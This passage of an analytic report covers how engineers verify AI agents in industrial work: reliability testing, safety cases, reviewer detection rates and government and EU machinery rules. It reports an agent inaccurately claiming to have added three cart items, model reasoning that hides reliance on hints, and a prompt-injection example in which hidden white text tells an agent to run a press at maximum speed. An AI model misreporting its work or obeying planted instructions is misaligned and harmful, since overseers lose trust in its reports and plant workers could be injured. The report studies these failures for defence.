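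The 1.04 factor was still missing. The engineer remembered it and asked the agent to add it. The session ended after 22 minutes with the same final output as the first engineer's.

The engineer had asked for a comparison with the design practice, and the agent's answer to that question was correct. But the factor was in the task description, which the published transcript doesn't show the agent opening in this session. An engineer who took the answer as confirmation that the job was finished would have passed on force values that were too low.

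The agent had standing instructions to make sure every step of the design practice was followed and to raise any mismatch immediately, but in the transcript it opened the design practice only when the engineer asked. Such instructions are therefore a poor substitute for a rule-based check, which would be easy to write here. Software could take an x-force from the delivery, convert it to newtons, multiply by 1.04 and compare the result with the output.

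The trial had only two engineers, so it can't show which style of supervision is safer. Delegating the whole task went more smoothly, probably because the agent began by reading everything. Working step by step took longer, but the second engineer learned how the tool behaved and noticed the omission.

### What ten successful runs prove

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues then ran the agent ten times on the same task with the same prompt and tools. Each run had to meet two acceptance criteria. Software compared the final loads with a reference, the first engineer's output, which a GKN expert had independently checked. A language model read the script and assessed whether it handled all four changes. All ten runs met both criteria, and the expert agreed with the language model's assessment each time.

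This agreement is weak evidence that the language model is a good judge. All ten scripts were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the expert just as often. The judge was Opus 4.6, the same model that wrote the scripts, so it may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. The comparison of numbers is more convincing, but it needs a known correct answer, which engineers don't have for a new delivery.

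The researchers use a measure called pass^k, under which an agent passes a task only if it succeeds in all *k* independent attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *p*^*k*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which an unbroken run of successes would happen only 5% of the time:

*p*^*k* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*k*)

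For ten runs, this gives 0.74. An agent with a 74% success rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all ten runs, so ten passes can't rule out a success rate that low. The table gives the bound for other numbers of runs, and the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass them all.

| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on success rate | Chance that a 90% reliable agent passes |
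|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 29 | 90% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | Practically zero |

The 90% and 99% levels come from aerospace materials, where engineers design with a strength that 90% or 99% of the material exceeds, at 95% confidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend much less for agents, with three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, and more if the task is critical or the agent is more autonomous. An agent that gets one analysis in ten wrong would pass a ten-run test about a third of the time.

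They keep the number low because every run costs money and takes computing time. That is not a strong reason for this task, because 299 runs at four and a half minutes each would take less than 23 hours one after another, and software could compare the results. Money and computing time matter more when a company has a large set of test cases, which the researchers expect to grow into the hundreds. Two hundred cases with 299 runs each would require almost 60,000 runs.

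Even 299 passes on the same case would show only that the agent handles this delivery reliably. There is more uncertainty about how it would handle the next delivery, which might mix two unit systems in one file or contain a correction that applies to only some of the points. For a fixed budget, a company would probably learn more from testing many different deliveries a few times each.

### The engineer remains accountable

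Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also defend the low number on the grounds that the agent only carries out the task. The engineer is still responsible for the output, and the company's usual quality checks stay in place.

This is a reasonable reply if the checks work. For example, if the agent gets 5% of analyses wrong and reviewers catch four out of five of those errors, only 1% of the analyses would go out wrong. But making an engineer accountable doesn't make a missing 4% easier to see, and the trial did not measure how many errors reviewers catch. GKN could measure this by planting errors in some of the agent's scripts and counting how many the engineers notice.

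The researchers also worry about how constant reviewing affects people. They say the agent can take over tasks that require skill with file formats and tools, but the engineer has to keep the ability to judge whether a result makes physical sense. In software engineering, they see agents taking away the pleasure of solving small problems and leaving a "hollow supervision role" whose more intense work exhausts people. They add that when earlier tools saved development time, this led companies to design more complex products, so the total time stayed about the same.

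The trial offers little evidence on this either way. Both engineers said the agent's actions were easy to follow, but each did only one short task, which is different from reviewing scripts like these all day. The researchers want companies to design the supervisor's role deliberately, and they take the second engineer's session as a sign that people can supervise an agent and learn the task at the same time. A company could, for instance, have new engineers work through each type of analysis step by step before they delegate it.

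### Testing again after a change

Test results apply only to the system tested. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require a company to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the documentation. Changes to the documentation matter because the agent takes its procedure from the design practice, so rewording a paragraph can change what the agent does. While preparing the trial, the researchers found that GKN's documents left out steps that experienced engineers carried out from memory. They had to write these steps down, and any later addition like this would require new tests.

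The tested system could also change without anyone deciding to change it, because the agent's instructions in the trial were to use the latest version of any tool unless the user specified another. A new release of the loads tool would therefore alter the system, which conflicts with the researchers' own requirement to fix versions. Naming an exact version in the instructions would solve the problem.

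Keeping a hosted model at one version is harder, because the vendor can withdraw that version. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies that develop software. One company needed earlier model versions to remain available so that it could reproduce old results, and considered this a matter for the contract with the vendor.

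Each change requires running 200 test cases ten times each. Experts can't read anywhere near 2,000 runs, so the company depends on automatic checks, including language models as judges. Before relying on a judge, the company should test it on scripts with known errors, such as one that omits the 1.04 factor.

### What engineering companies say they need

One of the main reasons companies don't use agents more is that they lack good ways to verify the agents' work. For *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) conducted 33 interviews at 28 organisations, ranging from NASA and Siemens to small circuit-board makers. They conclude that a lack of engineering-grade verification may be the biggest barrier to using AI in safety-critical work. Organisations said they could not use AI for their most critical tasks until the methods for verifying it matched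 those for conventional engineering tools.

Many interviewees were uneasy that a language model can give different answers to the same question. An engineer at a defence robotics company said that when conventional software fails, the team can replay the data and find the line of code responsible, but that this is very difficult with a "black-box" AI.

GKN's arrangement addresses much of this concern. The agent may write a different script each time, but a finished script is ordinary software that gives the same loads every time it runs on the same data. If the script contains a wrong factor, an engineer can find the line with the error. An omission is harder to find because it leaves no faulty line, so the reviewer has to know what the script should have included.

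The interviewees also wanted companies to log an agent's outputs and to be able to replay its tool actions and see exactly what it had changed, not only the final result. Some had built their own combinations of duplicate checks, human review and logging, each starting more or less from scratch because there was no common standard.

They disagreed about how much existing reviews need to change. A manager at a large defence contractor applies the same checkpoints to AI decisions as to human ones. A NASA engineer would keep the agency's design reviews but thought they might need additional automated checks and more frequent human review, because agents will speed up development. The engineer's position seems safer, because if agents triple the number of analyses and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can give each analysis only a third as much attention.

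Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found a similar bottleneck. At four of their 12 companies, experimental systems could do more than the companies allowed in everyday work. One of these companies, in a safety-regulated field, had several agents assess the risks of malfunctions, but a person made the final evaluation. A participant there explained that people in safety work have to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it daily, and that nobody could document these well enough for a system whose behaviour varied.

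Neither group of companies was a random sample. Eight of Edwards and colleagues' 28 organisations develop AI or engineering software, so they have a commercial interest in how people see the technology. Verification is only one of several obstacles. Many companies keep their data in scattered files that software can't easily read, can't send confidential designs to a cloud service, or use old programs that an agent can't operate. The GKN trial avoided most of these problems because it used text files, a written procedure and a tool that had a version of its documentation for language models.

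### From test results to a safety case

Older safety-critical industries bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the nuclear, defence and automotive industries, among others, have accepted safety cases for six decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for AI safety cases, with categories of claims, arguments and evidence.

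Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe evidence that could support claims about an agent. A claim that the agent stays within safe limits could rest on a hazard analysis, software that monitors it while it runs, and a tested fallback. A claim that it is reliable needs stress tests and test cases at the edge of its intended use. A claim that people can audit it needs logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and records of which version was in use. The researchers favor graded certification, as in aviation and the car industry.

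Pradas-Gómez and colleagues don't present a safety case for their agent, but their trial already supplies some of the evidence that one would need.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the GKN trial |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds and follows every instruction that applies | Correct runs on many different deliveries, some with unannounced changes | Ten correct runs on one delivery, with two of the four changes announced |
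| The calculations are right | Validation of each tool, and a review of any calculation in the agent's own script | A certified tool and an expert's check of the reference output |
| Reviewers catch wrong results | Tests with planted errors, for engineers and for the language-model judge | One omission that an engineer remembered |
| An auditor can reconstruct the work | Stored scripts, logs and exact versions | Published scripts and transcripts |
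| The evidence applies to the current system | New tests after every change | A requirement to repeat the tests |

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a more detailed scheme that divides an engineering workflow into small units and keeps a record for each. The record contains the requirement, how the company checks it, what happens if the check fails, and the evidence that the check works. In some units, the AI's output must pass a fixed software check or a statistically tested check. In others, a named person must decide whether to accept the output, an established tool continues to do the work, or AI is excluded. In the GKN task, the loads tool would still convert measurement units, and an engineer would have to accept the agent's script.

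Tan tried the scheme on the analysis of part of an aircraft wing spar, divided into 17 units. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 software checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable. But stresses in a finite element model can change when engineers divide the part more finely, and for some criteria the evidence that they had stopped changing did not meet the standard set in advance. Tan did not count those criteria as passed and referred them to engineering judgement.

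Tan stresses that approving a check does not prove that it captures the real requirement. The second engineer's last check at GKN is an example, because the approved document didn't contain the factor.

Tan's statistically tested checks use the same arithmetic as pass^k, but they need outputs from independent examples of the work the system will actually do, so 299 runs on one delivery would not count. A decision that a company makes only once has no such series of examples, so it can't have this kind of statistical guarantee.

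An agent doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, since engineers make mistakes too. Tan derives a condition for when a checked agent does at least as well as the existing process, assuming that the work the check rejects goes to a fallback as good as that process:

improvement ≥ *a* × (*q* − *e* − *g*)

Here *a* is the share of outputs that the check accepts, and *q* is the share of those same cases that the existing process would get wrong. Among the accepted outputs, *e* is the share that fail the formal criteria, and *g* is the share that meet them but miss the real requirement. Suppose the check accepts 80% of outputs, engineers would get 3% of those cases wrong, and *e* and *g* are 1% each. The share of correct results then rises by at least 0.8 percentage points.

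The comparison has to use the cases that the check accepts, which may be the easy ones, where engineers rarely make mistakes. If engineers got only 1% of those cases wrong, the formula would no longer guarantee any improvement. A company therefore needs to know how often its own engineers get this work wrong, but the GKN trial had no group working without the agent.

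## Explanations, records and whether reviewers notice errors

GKN's engineers had a script and its output files to review. Other systems also give the reviewer the agent's reasons, a source for each number and the result of an automatic check. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a machining adviser that supplies all three. It recommends corrections for titanium rotor blades, and an engineer reviews them before changing the machine's program.

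### Four agents and one correction

A finished blade differs slightly from its design because the thin metal bends under the cutter, the tool wears and the machine doesn't follow its path exactly. The researchers made 16 blades and scanned each one at 15 pairs of points, with one point of each pair on either side of the blade. MAKA splits the deviation at each location into three parts:

deviation of blade *n* = *p* + *c* + *b* × (*n* − 1)

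Here *p* is the path error, calculated by a simulation of the machine. The drift *b* is the change in error from one blade to the next, a rough sign of tool wear, and *c* is the constant remainder. Suppose *p* is 0.002 inches, *c* is 0.003 inches and *b* is 0.0002 inches per blade. Blade 16 would be off by 0.008 inches, of which 0.003 comes from drift. A new tool might remove the drift but would not affect the path error.

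Four agents share the work. The Central agent interprets the engineer's request and passes it on. The Analysis agent does the calculations, but it may report a number only if a deterministic tool produced it. The Knowledge Graph agent looks up facts in a graph of 2,701 statements that a language model extracted from four papers on machining titanium, and it must cite the statements it uses. The Critic agent screens each answer before the engineer sees it.

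Each number links to the tool call that produced it. The critic checks that the answer fits the request, that every number has such a link, that every borrowed rule cites a statement, and that the correction is plausible and within limits. It can accept the answer, send it back, or escalate it to a person with a list of the failed checks. If the answer still fails after a set number of attempts, the critic must escalate it. An engineer can overrule the critic, and the system records this.

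In one published example, an operator asks MAKA for corrections for "parts 4 to 16". MAKA returns two values for each location, one for the tool's length and one for its radius. The first two are 0.002497 and 0.001164. Because the tool is tilted by 25°, both should come from a single correction along its axis. An engineer could confirm this in a minute, since 0.002755 × cos 25° is 0.002497 and 0.002755 × sin 25° is 0.001164.

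It is harder to tell whether MAKA answered the right question. "Parts 4 to 16" presumably means blades 4 to 16, but the text above the results refers to inspection pairs 4 to 16, which are locations on a blade, and the results cover all 15 locations. A number can be correctly linked to its tool call and still come from the wrong blades. The engineer would have to look at the call's arguments to see which blades were used.

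In another example, MAKA gets a picture of simulation results and reports a lowest displacement of 0.00010. None of the main tools that Hoang and colleagues list can read pictures, so the model seems to have read the number directly from the picture, which the tools-only rule is meant to prevent.

### What the evaluation covered

The researchers tested MAKA on 75 questions with six open-weight models and compared its tool calls with those in expert-written scripts. When a question needed only one call, a single model with the same tools often did as well as MAKA. MAKA's advantage was much larger on questions that needed two calls in the right order, reaching 87.5 percentage points for one model.

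To test the critic, the researchers withheld about 30% of the hints about which tools a question required, and ran each question with and without the critic. They scored tool choice on a scale where 1 means the agent used exactly the required tools. The critic raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.67. It fully repaired 61% of the runs with withheld hints, ranging from 45% to 81% across the models.

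The critic can therefore often notice that a tool is missing. But the test included no corrections with the wrong sign or a dangerous size, so it provides little evidence about the safety checks. Hoang and colleagues also don't report how often the critic sends back sound answers. Access to the knowledge graph raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about machining from 47% to 57%, so 43% of the answers were still wrong.

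The researchers tested the corrections only in simulation, where the predicted deviation fell from around 0.01 inches to about 0.001 inches over most of the blade. They expect MAKA to reduce the mental load on engineers, but they did not have engineers review its recommendations.

### Four kinds of material for a reviewer

A reviewer may see four kinds of material, and a single screen can easily mix them together.

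| Material | Example for a rotor blade | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The call that calculated the correction, with the range of blades as an argument | Establishing what the agent did | Leaves out whatever the software didn't log |
| Provenance | The link from 0.002497 to that call and to the inspection file | Checking a number | The link can be correct and the data wrong |
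| Stated reasons | "The drift suggests a worn tool" | Suggesting what to check | May not be what drove the answer |
| Internal evidence | A measurement of how strongly one sentence in the prompt affected the answer | Research into why a model answers as it does | Usually requires access to the model's internals |

A trace is reliable only if ordinary software records it. Many agents also write summaries of their own work, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats these summaries as a separate layer from the logged tool calls. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. In one session, the agent reported adding three items to a shopping cart, but the browser showed two. The participant believed the agent's report and ended up with the wrong order.

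### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains why this reasoning may not cause the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. But the prompt can also determine the answer directly, in which case the reasoning may look convincing without having affected the answer.

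To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether it mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies this method to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam-style questions. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the hinted wrong answer. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 20% for one model to 95% for another. The rate was 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, the model the robot engineers at AKE used.

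Someone who reads only the final answer may therefore get a different account than someone who reads the reasoning, but the reasoning can also leave out the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. The tests used exam questions, and some models may have picked the hinted answer for other reasons, so the rates could be quite different in a factory.

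A work order might contain a hint, such as a remark that the last shift suspected a worn tool. The agent then recommends a new tool and cites drift in the inspection data. The drift may be real, but the agent may have based its recommendation on the remark. An engineer can test this by deleting the remark and running the agent again. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar tests of the reasoning itself, in which researchers cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt the reasoning, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

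A reason can also come from a good source without explaining the case at hand. MAKA used the knowledge graph to answer a question about blade deflection. Its answer was that deflection increases significantly when the frequency of the cutting force exceeds 1,500 hertz. The inspection data contain no force frequencies, so this explanation is only a hypothesis for these 16 blades.

### Which of them can settle a dispute

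Suppose an engineer approves a wrong correction, the cutter hits a clamp and a fragment injures someone. The plant and the software supplier blame each other. Investigators can look for the cause without relying on the model's explanation of what it did. The trace shows which value the agent proposed, and the approval record shows what the engineer accepted. The provenance identifies the inspection file and the tool that did the calculation, so an independent expert can repeat it. If the expert gets a different number from the same data, the tool is probably at fault. If the number is the same, investigators check whether the agent used the right blades and the right sign.

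The model's stated reasons can establish what the engineer knew when approving the correction, but they are poor evidence of why the model proposed the value. If the engineer read in the explanation that the value was within limits when it was not, that matters for deciding who was at fault.

Evidence about the model's internals is even less likely to help. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses gradients, which indicate how much a small change in each piece of text would change the answer. Investigators need the model's weights to calculate these, and vendors of closed models don't release them. Rerunning the stored prompt many times, with and without a suspicious sentence, is more practical, but it requires the same version of the model. It also shows what the model tends to do, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

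### How often people notice that an agent is acting wrongly

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people recruited online. Each participant used an agent to do three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and booking a trip. The researchers had set up the agents to behave as if an outsider had compromised them, so the output was biased or flawed, or it leaked private information. Participants did not know that this was a security test. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

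Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases when they saw a single notice at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious and required participants to acknowledge it raised the rate to 25%. These rates are generous because they count "unsure" as noticing. Participants correctly described the problem in only 2.7% of cases with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

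The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where participants had to compare detailed itineraries. An alert on an approval screen would probably work better if it also showed the operator the reading that could confirm or rule out the problem.

Participants who missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterwards, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well designed. Adding a general warning to a plant's approval screen could therefore make operators less careful.

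Li and colleagues also found that technical professionals noticed problems slightly less often than other participants, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". The gap was only 3 to 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The sizes of the three groups are also unclear, since the description of the experiment lists about 100 people in each and the results list 183, 60 and 60. Only five participants worked in engineering. A deliberate deception may also be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake such as a wrong sign.

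### Checking without finding the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes closer to those an agent would make when writing machine programs. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had told the programmers that these tests covered only basic functions.

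The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they got the code wrong.

Lack of effort explains little of this, because the programmers ran some extra check in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 40 attempts, they examined a risk relevant to the task. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised the defect. In the other five, they misread the evidence.

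One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. To find it, a programmer had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. Similarly, an engineer who tested the faulty press program from the section on PLCs only with the guard closed would never see that the press keeps moving after the guard opens.

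Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Test reports would be more useful if they also listed the requirements that no test has covered.

The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects before seeing their results from the first three tasks and 51% afterwards. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. A visible failure may also have made them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the effect is uncertain, but it is worrying for a plant where hundreds of correct commands may separate two errors.

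### A better display made people more confident

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to help reviewers by improving the display of a browser agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, and marked each requirement the agent had met.

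The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new display, they took 230 seconds to find an error instead of 271. But they were more confident when they missed one, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The marks may be part of the reason, because the new display marked a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. MAKA's critic could have a similar effect, since an engineer may look less closely at a recommendation that has already passed a list of checks. To limit this, the screen could show what software has verified separately from what the agent has only reported.

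In an earlier test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks differed. For a rotor blade, such a list could include the blades MAKA used, the direction that counts as positive, and the assumption that drift is the same from each blade to the next.

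### Few of these people work in factories

None of these three experiments tested plant operators. The trials at AKE and GKN involved only six engineers in total, and neither measured what share of an agent's errors a reviewer catches. The problem extends beyond factories, as Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* and criticise explainable-AI research for too rarely testing systems with their intended users. The studies also have conflicting results on whether people show automation bias.

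Operators might notice a larger share of errors than the participants in these experiments did, because they know their machines and a wrong command has real consequences for them. They might also notice a smaller share, because errors would be far rarer on a well-run line than in the experiments and operators often have less time. A plant will have to measure its own detection rate, since it can't assume one from another field.

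### When the reviewer is a language model

A plant could also have a second language model review the first one's work, as MAKA does with its critic. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how a written account of the agent's work affects such a reviewer. No people took part in the study, so its findings concern only models.

Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one requirement, such as the budget. The evidence of the error was always visible. The researchers varied only the accompanying account, from none to a detailed one with a claim that everything had been verified. The accounts came from a template, so they were not records of real tool calls.

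The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average at every level of detail, but they rejected more of the correct recommendations when given a detailed account (60%) than when given none (39%). In signal detection theory, this means their sensitivity (the ability to tell good recommendations from bad) hardly changed, while their criterion (the threshold for rejecting a recommendation) shifted towards rejection.

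The effect depended heavily on the model. The share of correct recommendations that Qwen3-next-80b rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while Opus 4.6's share rose from 22% to 30%. Qwen was also as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a plant could not use its confidence to filter out its mistakes.

The models made false rejections partly because they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Once the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, false rejections fell sharply, from 96% to 65% for Qwen with the most elaborate account. Provenance similarly identifies the source of a number, so it may help an automatic reviewer even if people rarely look at it. Chen and colleagues caution that their models might miss better-hidden errors.

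### The arithmetic of two hundred commands

Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands in a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 75% of the errors. There are then four wrong commands, of which the reviewer catches three and misses one. In general:

missed errors = commands × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The 200 commands, the 2% and the 75% are assumptions. The table keeps the first two but replaces the 75% with measured rates. Its last column also assumes that the reviewer has the same, independent chance of catching each of the four errors.

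| Catch rate | Source | Missed out of 4 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Assumption | 1.0 | 68% |
| 54% | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, both displays | 1.8 | 91% |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2.4 | 98% |
| 25% | Li and colleagues, interrupting alert | 3.0 | Over 99% |
| 8.6% | Li and colleagues, single notice | 3.7 | Over 99% |

Even if operators catch 75% of errors, which is optimistic, at least one wrong command will get through on about two days out of three. If they catch only 39%, the plant would have to cut the agent's error rate from 2% to about 0.8% to average one missed error a day. Better tools or a rule-based check could plausibly achieve that, and might be easier than doubling a tired operator's attention.

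A second reviewer helps less when some errors are hard for everyone, because both reviewers mostly catch the same easy ones. If two people each catch 39% of errors independently, together they catch 63%. But in the programming study, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If half the errors in a plant were as hard to catch as those in the first task and the rest were as easy as those in the second, one reviewer would catch about 42% of them and two would catch 55%. If all the errors were equally hard, two would catch 66%.

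Reviewers would also reject some of the 196 correct commands. With the ordinary display, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study rejected 2 of 24 correct answers, which would mean about 16 needless rejections a day. Chen and colleagues' models would reject 76 correct commands if given no account of the agent's work and 118 if given a detailed one. A plant that sent all of these rejected commands to an operator would gain little from the automatic reviewer.

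A factory can plant wrong commands to measure how often its operators catch them, but it needs a fair number, and software has to stop them from reaching the machine. If operators catch 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If the agent issues about four wrong commands a day, operators could then miss anywhere from one every three days to two a day.

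## What government guidance and machinery law require

If operators miss a large share of an agent's errors, a plant needs protections that don't depend on their attention. Much of what governments had published about such protections by December 2026 was advice. The binding rules come mainly from machinery law, which changes in Europe on 20 January 2027.

### Advice from nine security agencies

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary and explicitly covers language models and AI agents. It is written for operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants, but most of it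 fits an ordinary factory too.

The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task at all, since an established method may do the job with less complexity.
3. Set up governance, which includes naming who is responsible, testing the system and checking which regulations apply.
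4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people notice failures and can run the plant without the AI.

NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarizes the second principle as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. By that standard, a plant would not need an agent for the six welding questions, because a short script could answer them.

### Where language models belong

The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, whose levels are roughly the same as those of ISA-95. Predictive models, which learn from data to forecast events such as equipment failures, typically work at levels 0 to 3, from the sensors up to site-wide supervision. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, the business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid other uses, but the Erlangen set-up, in which a model's tool calls wrote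 directly to a PLC, is well outside that practice.

CISA is stricter about safety in operational technology (OT). It states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. CISA uses "safety" to mean functional safety, so this advice covers deciding whether a press may close while someone is near it, but not choosing a production speed within safe limits.

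CISA also recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An agent that only gives advice can work this way, but one that issues write commands needs some route into the plant. As a compromise, the agent could leave its proposals in a queue outside the control network. Software inside the plant would fetch each proposal, check it and show it to an operator.

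### Prompt injection

The guidance lists prompt injection as one of the risks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

For example, an agent might read a toolmaker's data sheet to find the right speed for a new die. An attacker could have added an instruction in white text to set the press to its maximum speed. An engineer looking at the page would see nothing unusual, but the agent may follow the instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the plant's network, only to a document that the agent will open. Work orders, emails and web pages can carry such instructions too.

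Developers can train models to resist these attacks and can filter suspicious text, but neither method stops every attack. An approval step offers limited protection because the agent may present the planted speed with a convincing reason and a genuine source. A limit that the agent cannot change is more dependable because it applies whether a bad value comes from an attacker or an honest mistake.

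### Responsibility, logs and fallback

CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". To meet that responsibility, operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. If an agent logs in with an operator's account, investigators can't easily tell which of them changed a machine's speed, and the operator may be blamed.

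Operators should also know how many false alarms a system raises for each real problem, because staff may start to ignore a monitor that mostly flags correct commands.

The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide in advance when to do so. Its emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. In a press shop, someone therefore has to know the right speed for each die without asking the agent. The guidance recommends training to maintain such skills. Staff should also learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear themselves.

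The guidance encourages operators to look for AI whose decisions people can understand, but says it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. That uncertainty fits the evidence that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers.

### Testing, and a forum in Beijing

CISA recommends testing AI on separate equipment first, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. It doesn't specify a test that an agent must pass, and it notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

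China is working on such tests. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that a forum at an industrial AI conference in Beijing, held from 1 to 3 December 2026, covered how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability. The Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization hosted the conference. The forum can't bind factories, but common tests could become important if customers or regulators demanded them. The tests should include hidden faults, like the conveyor that reported success without moving the plate.

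### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

European machinery law is binding. The 2006 Machinery Directive covers machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027. The Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day, and TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no period in which both apply. A press already in use by then therefore stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

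In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements because the relevant standards would not be ready until late 2026. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no postponement as of 27 July 2026.

An annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) lists essential health and safety requirements for machines. A fault or logic error in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the system must withstand foreseeable attacks. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that could create a hazard.

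The requirement on starting a machine also covers significant changes in how it operates. A machine in automatic mode may make such a change without a person's involvement if this creates no hazard. The law therefore lets an agent change a machine's speed without a person approving each command, as long as the machine stays safe when a command is wrong.

New machines must also identify the software they need to operate safely and record every intervention in that software, even authorised ones, according to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*. The log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Whenever software in a safety function makes a decision, the machine must store the data and keep them for a year, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*.

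These records cover safety software, so they probably don't include an agent's ordinary speed commands. A plant could therefore comply with the regulation without having any record of why its press sped up.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body, not the maker, must assess. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before the maker sells it, such as the network that detects people in Huang and colleagues' robot cell, so a maker would be unwise to assume that such a model is excluded.

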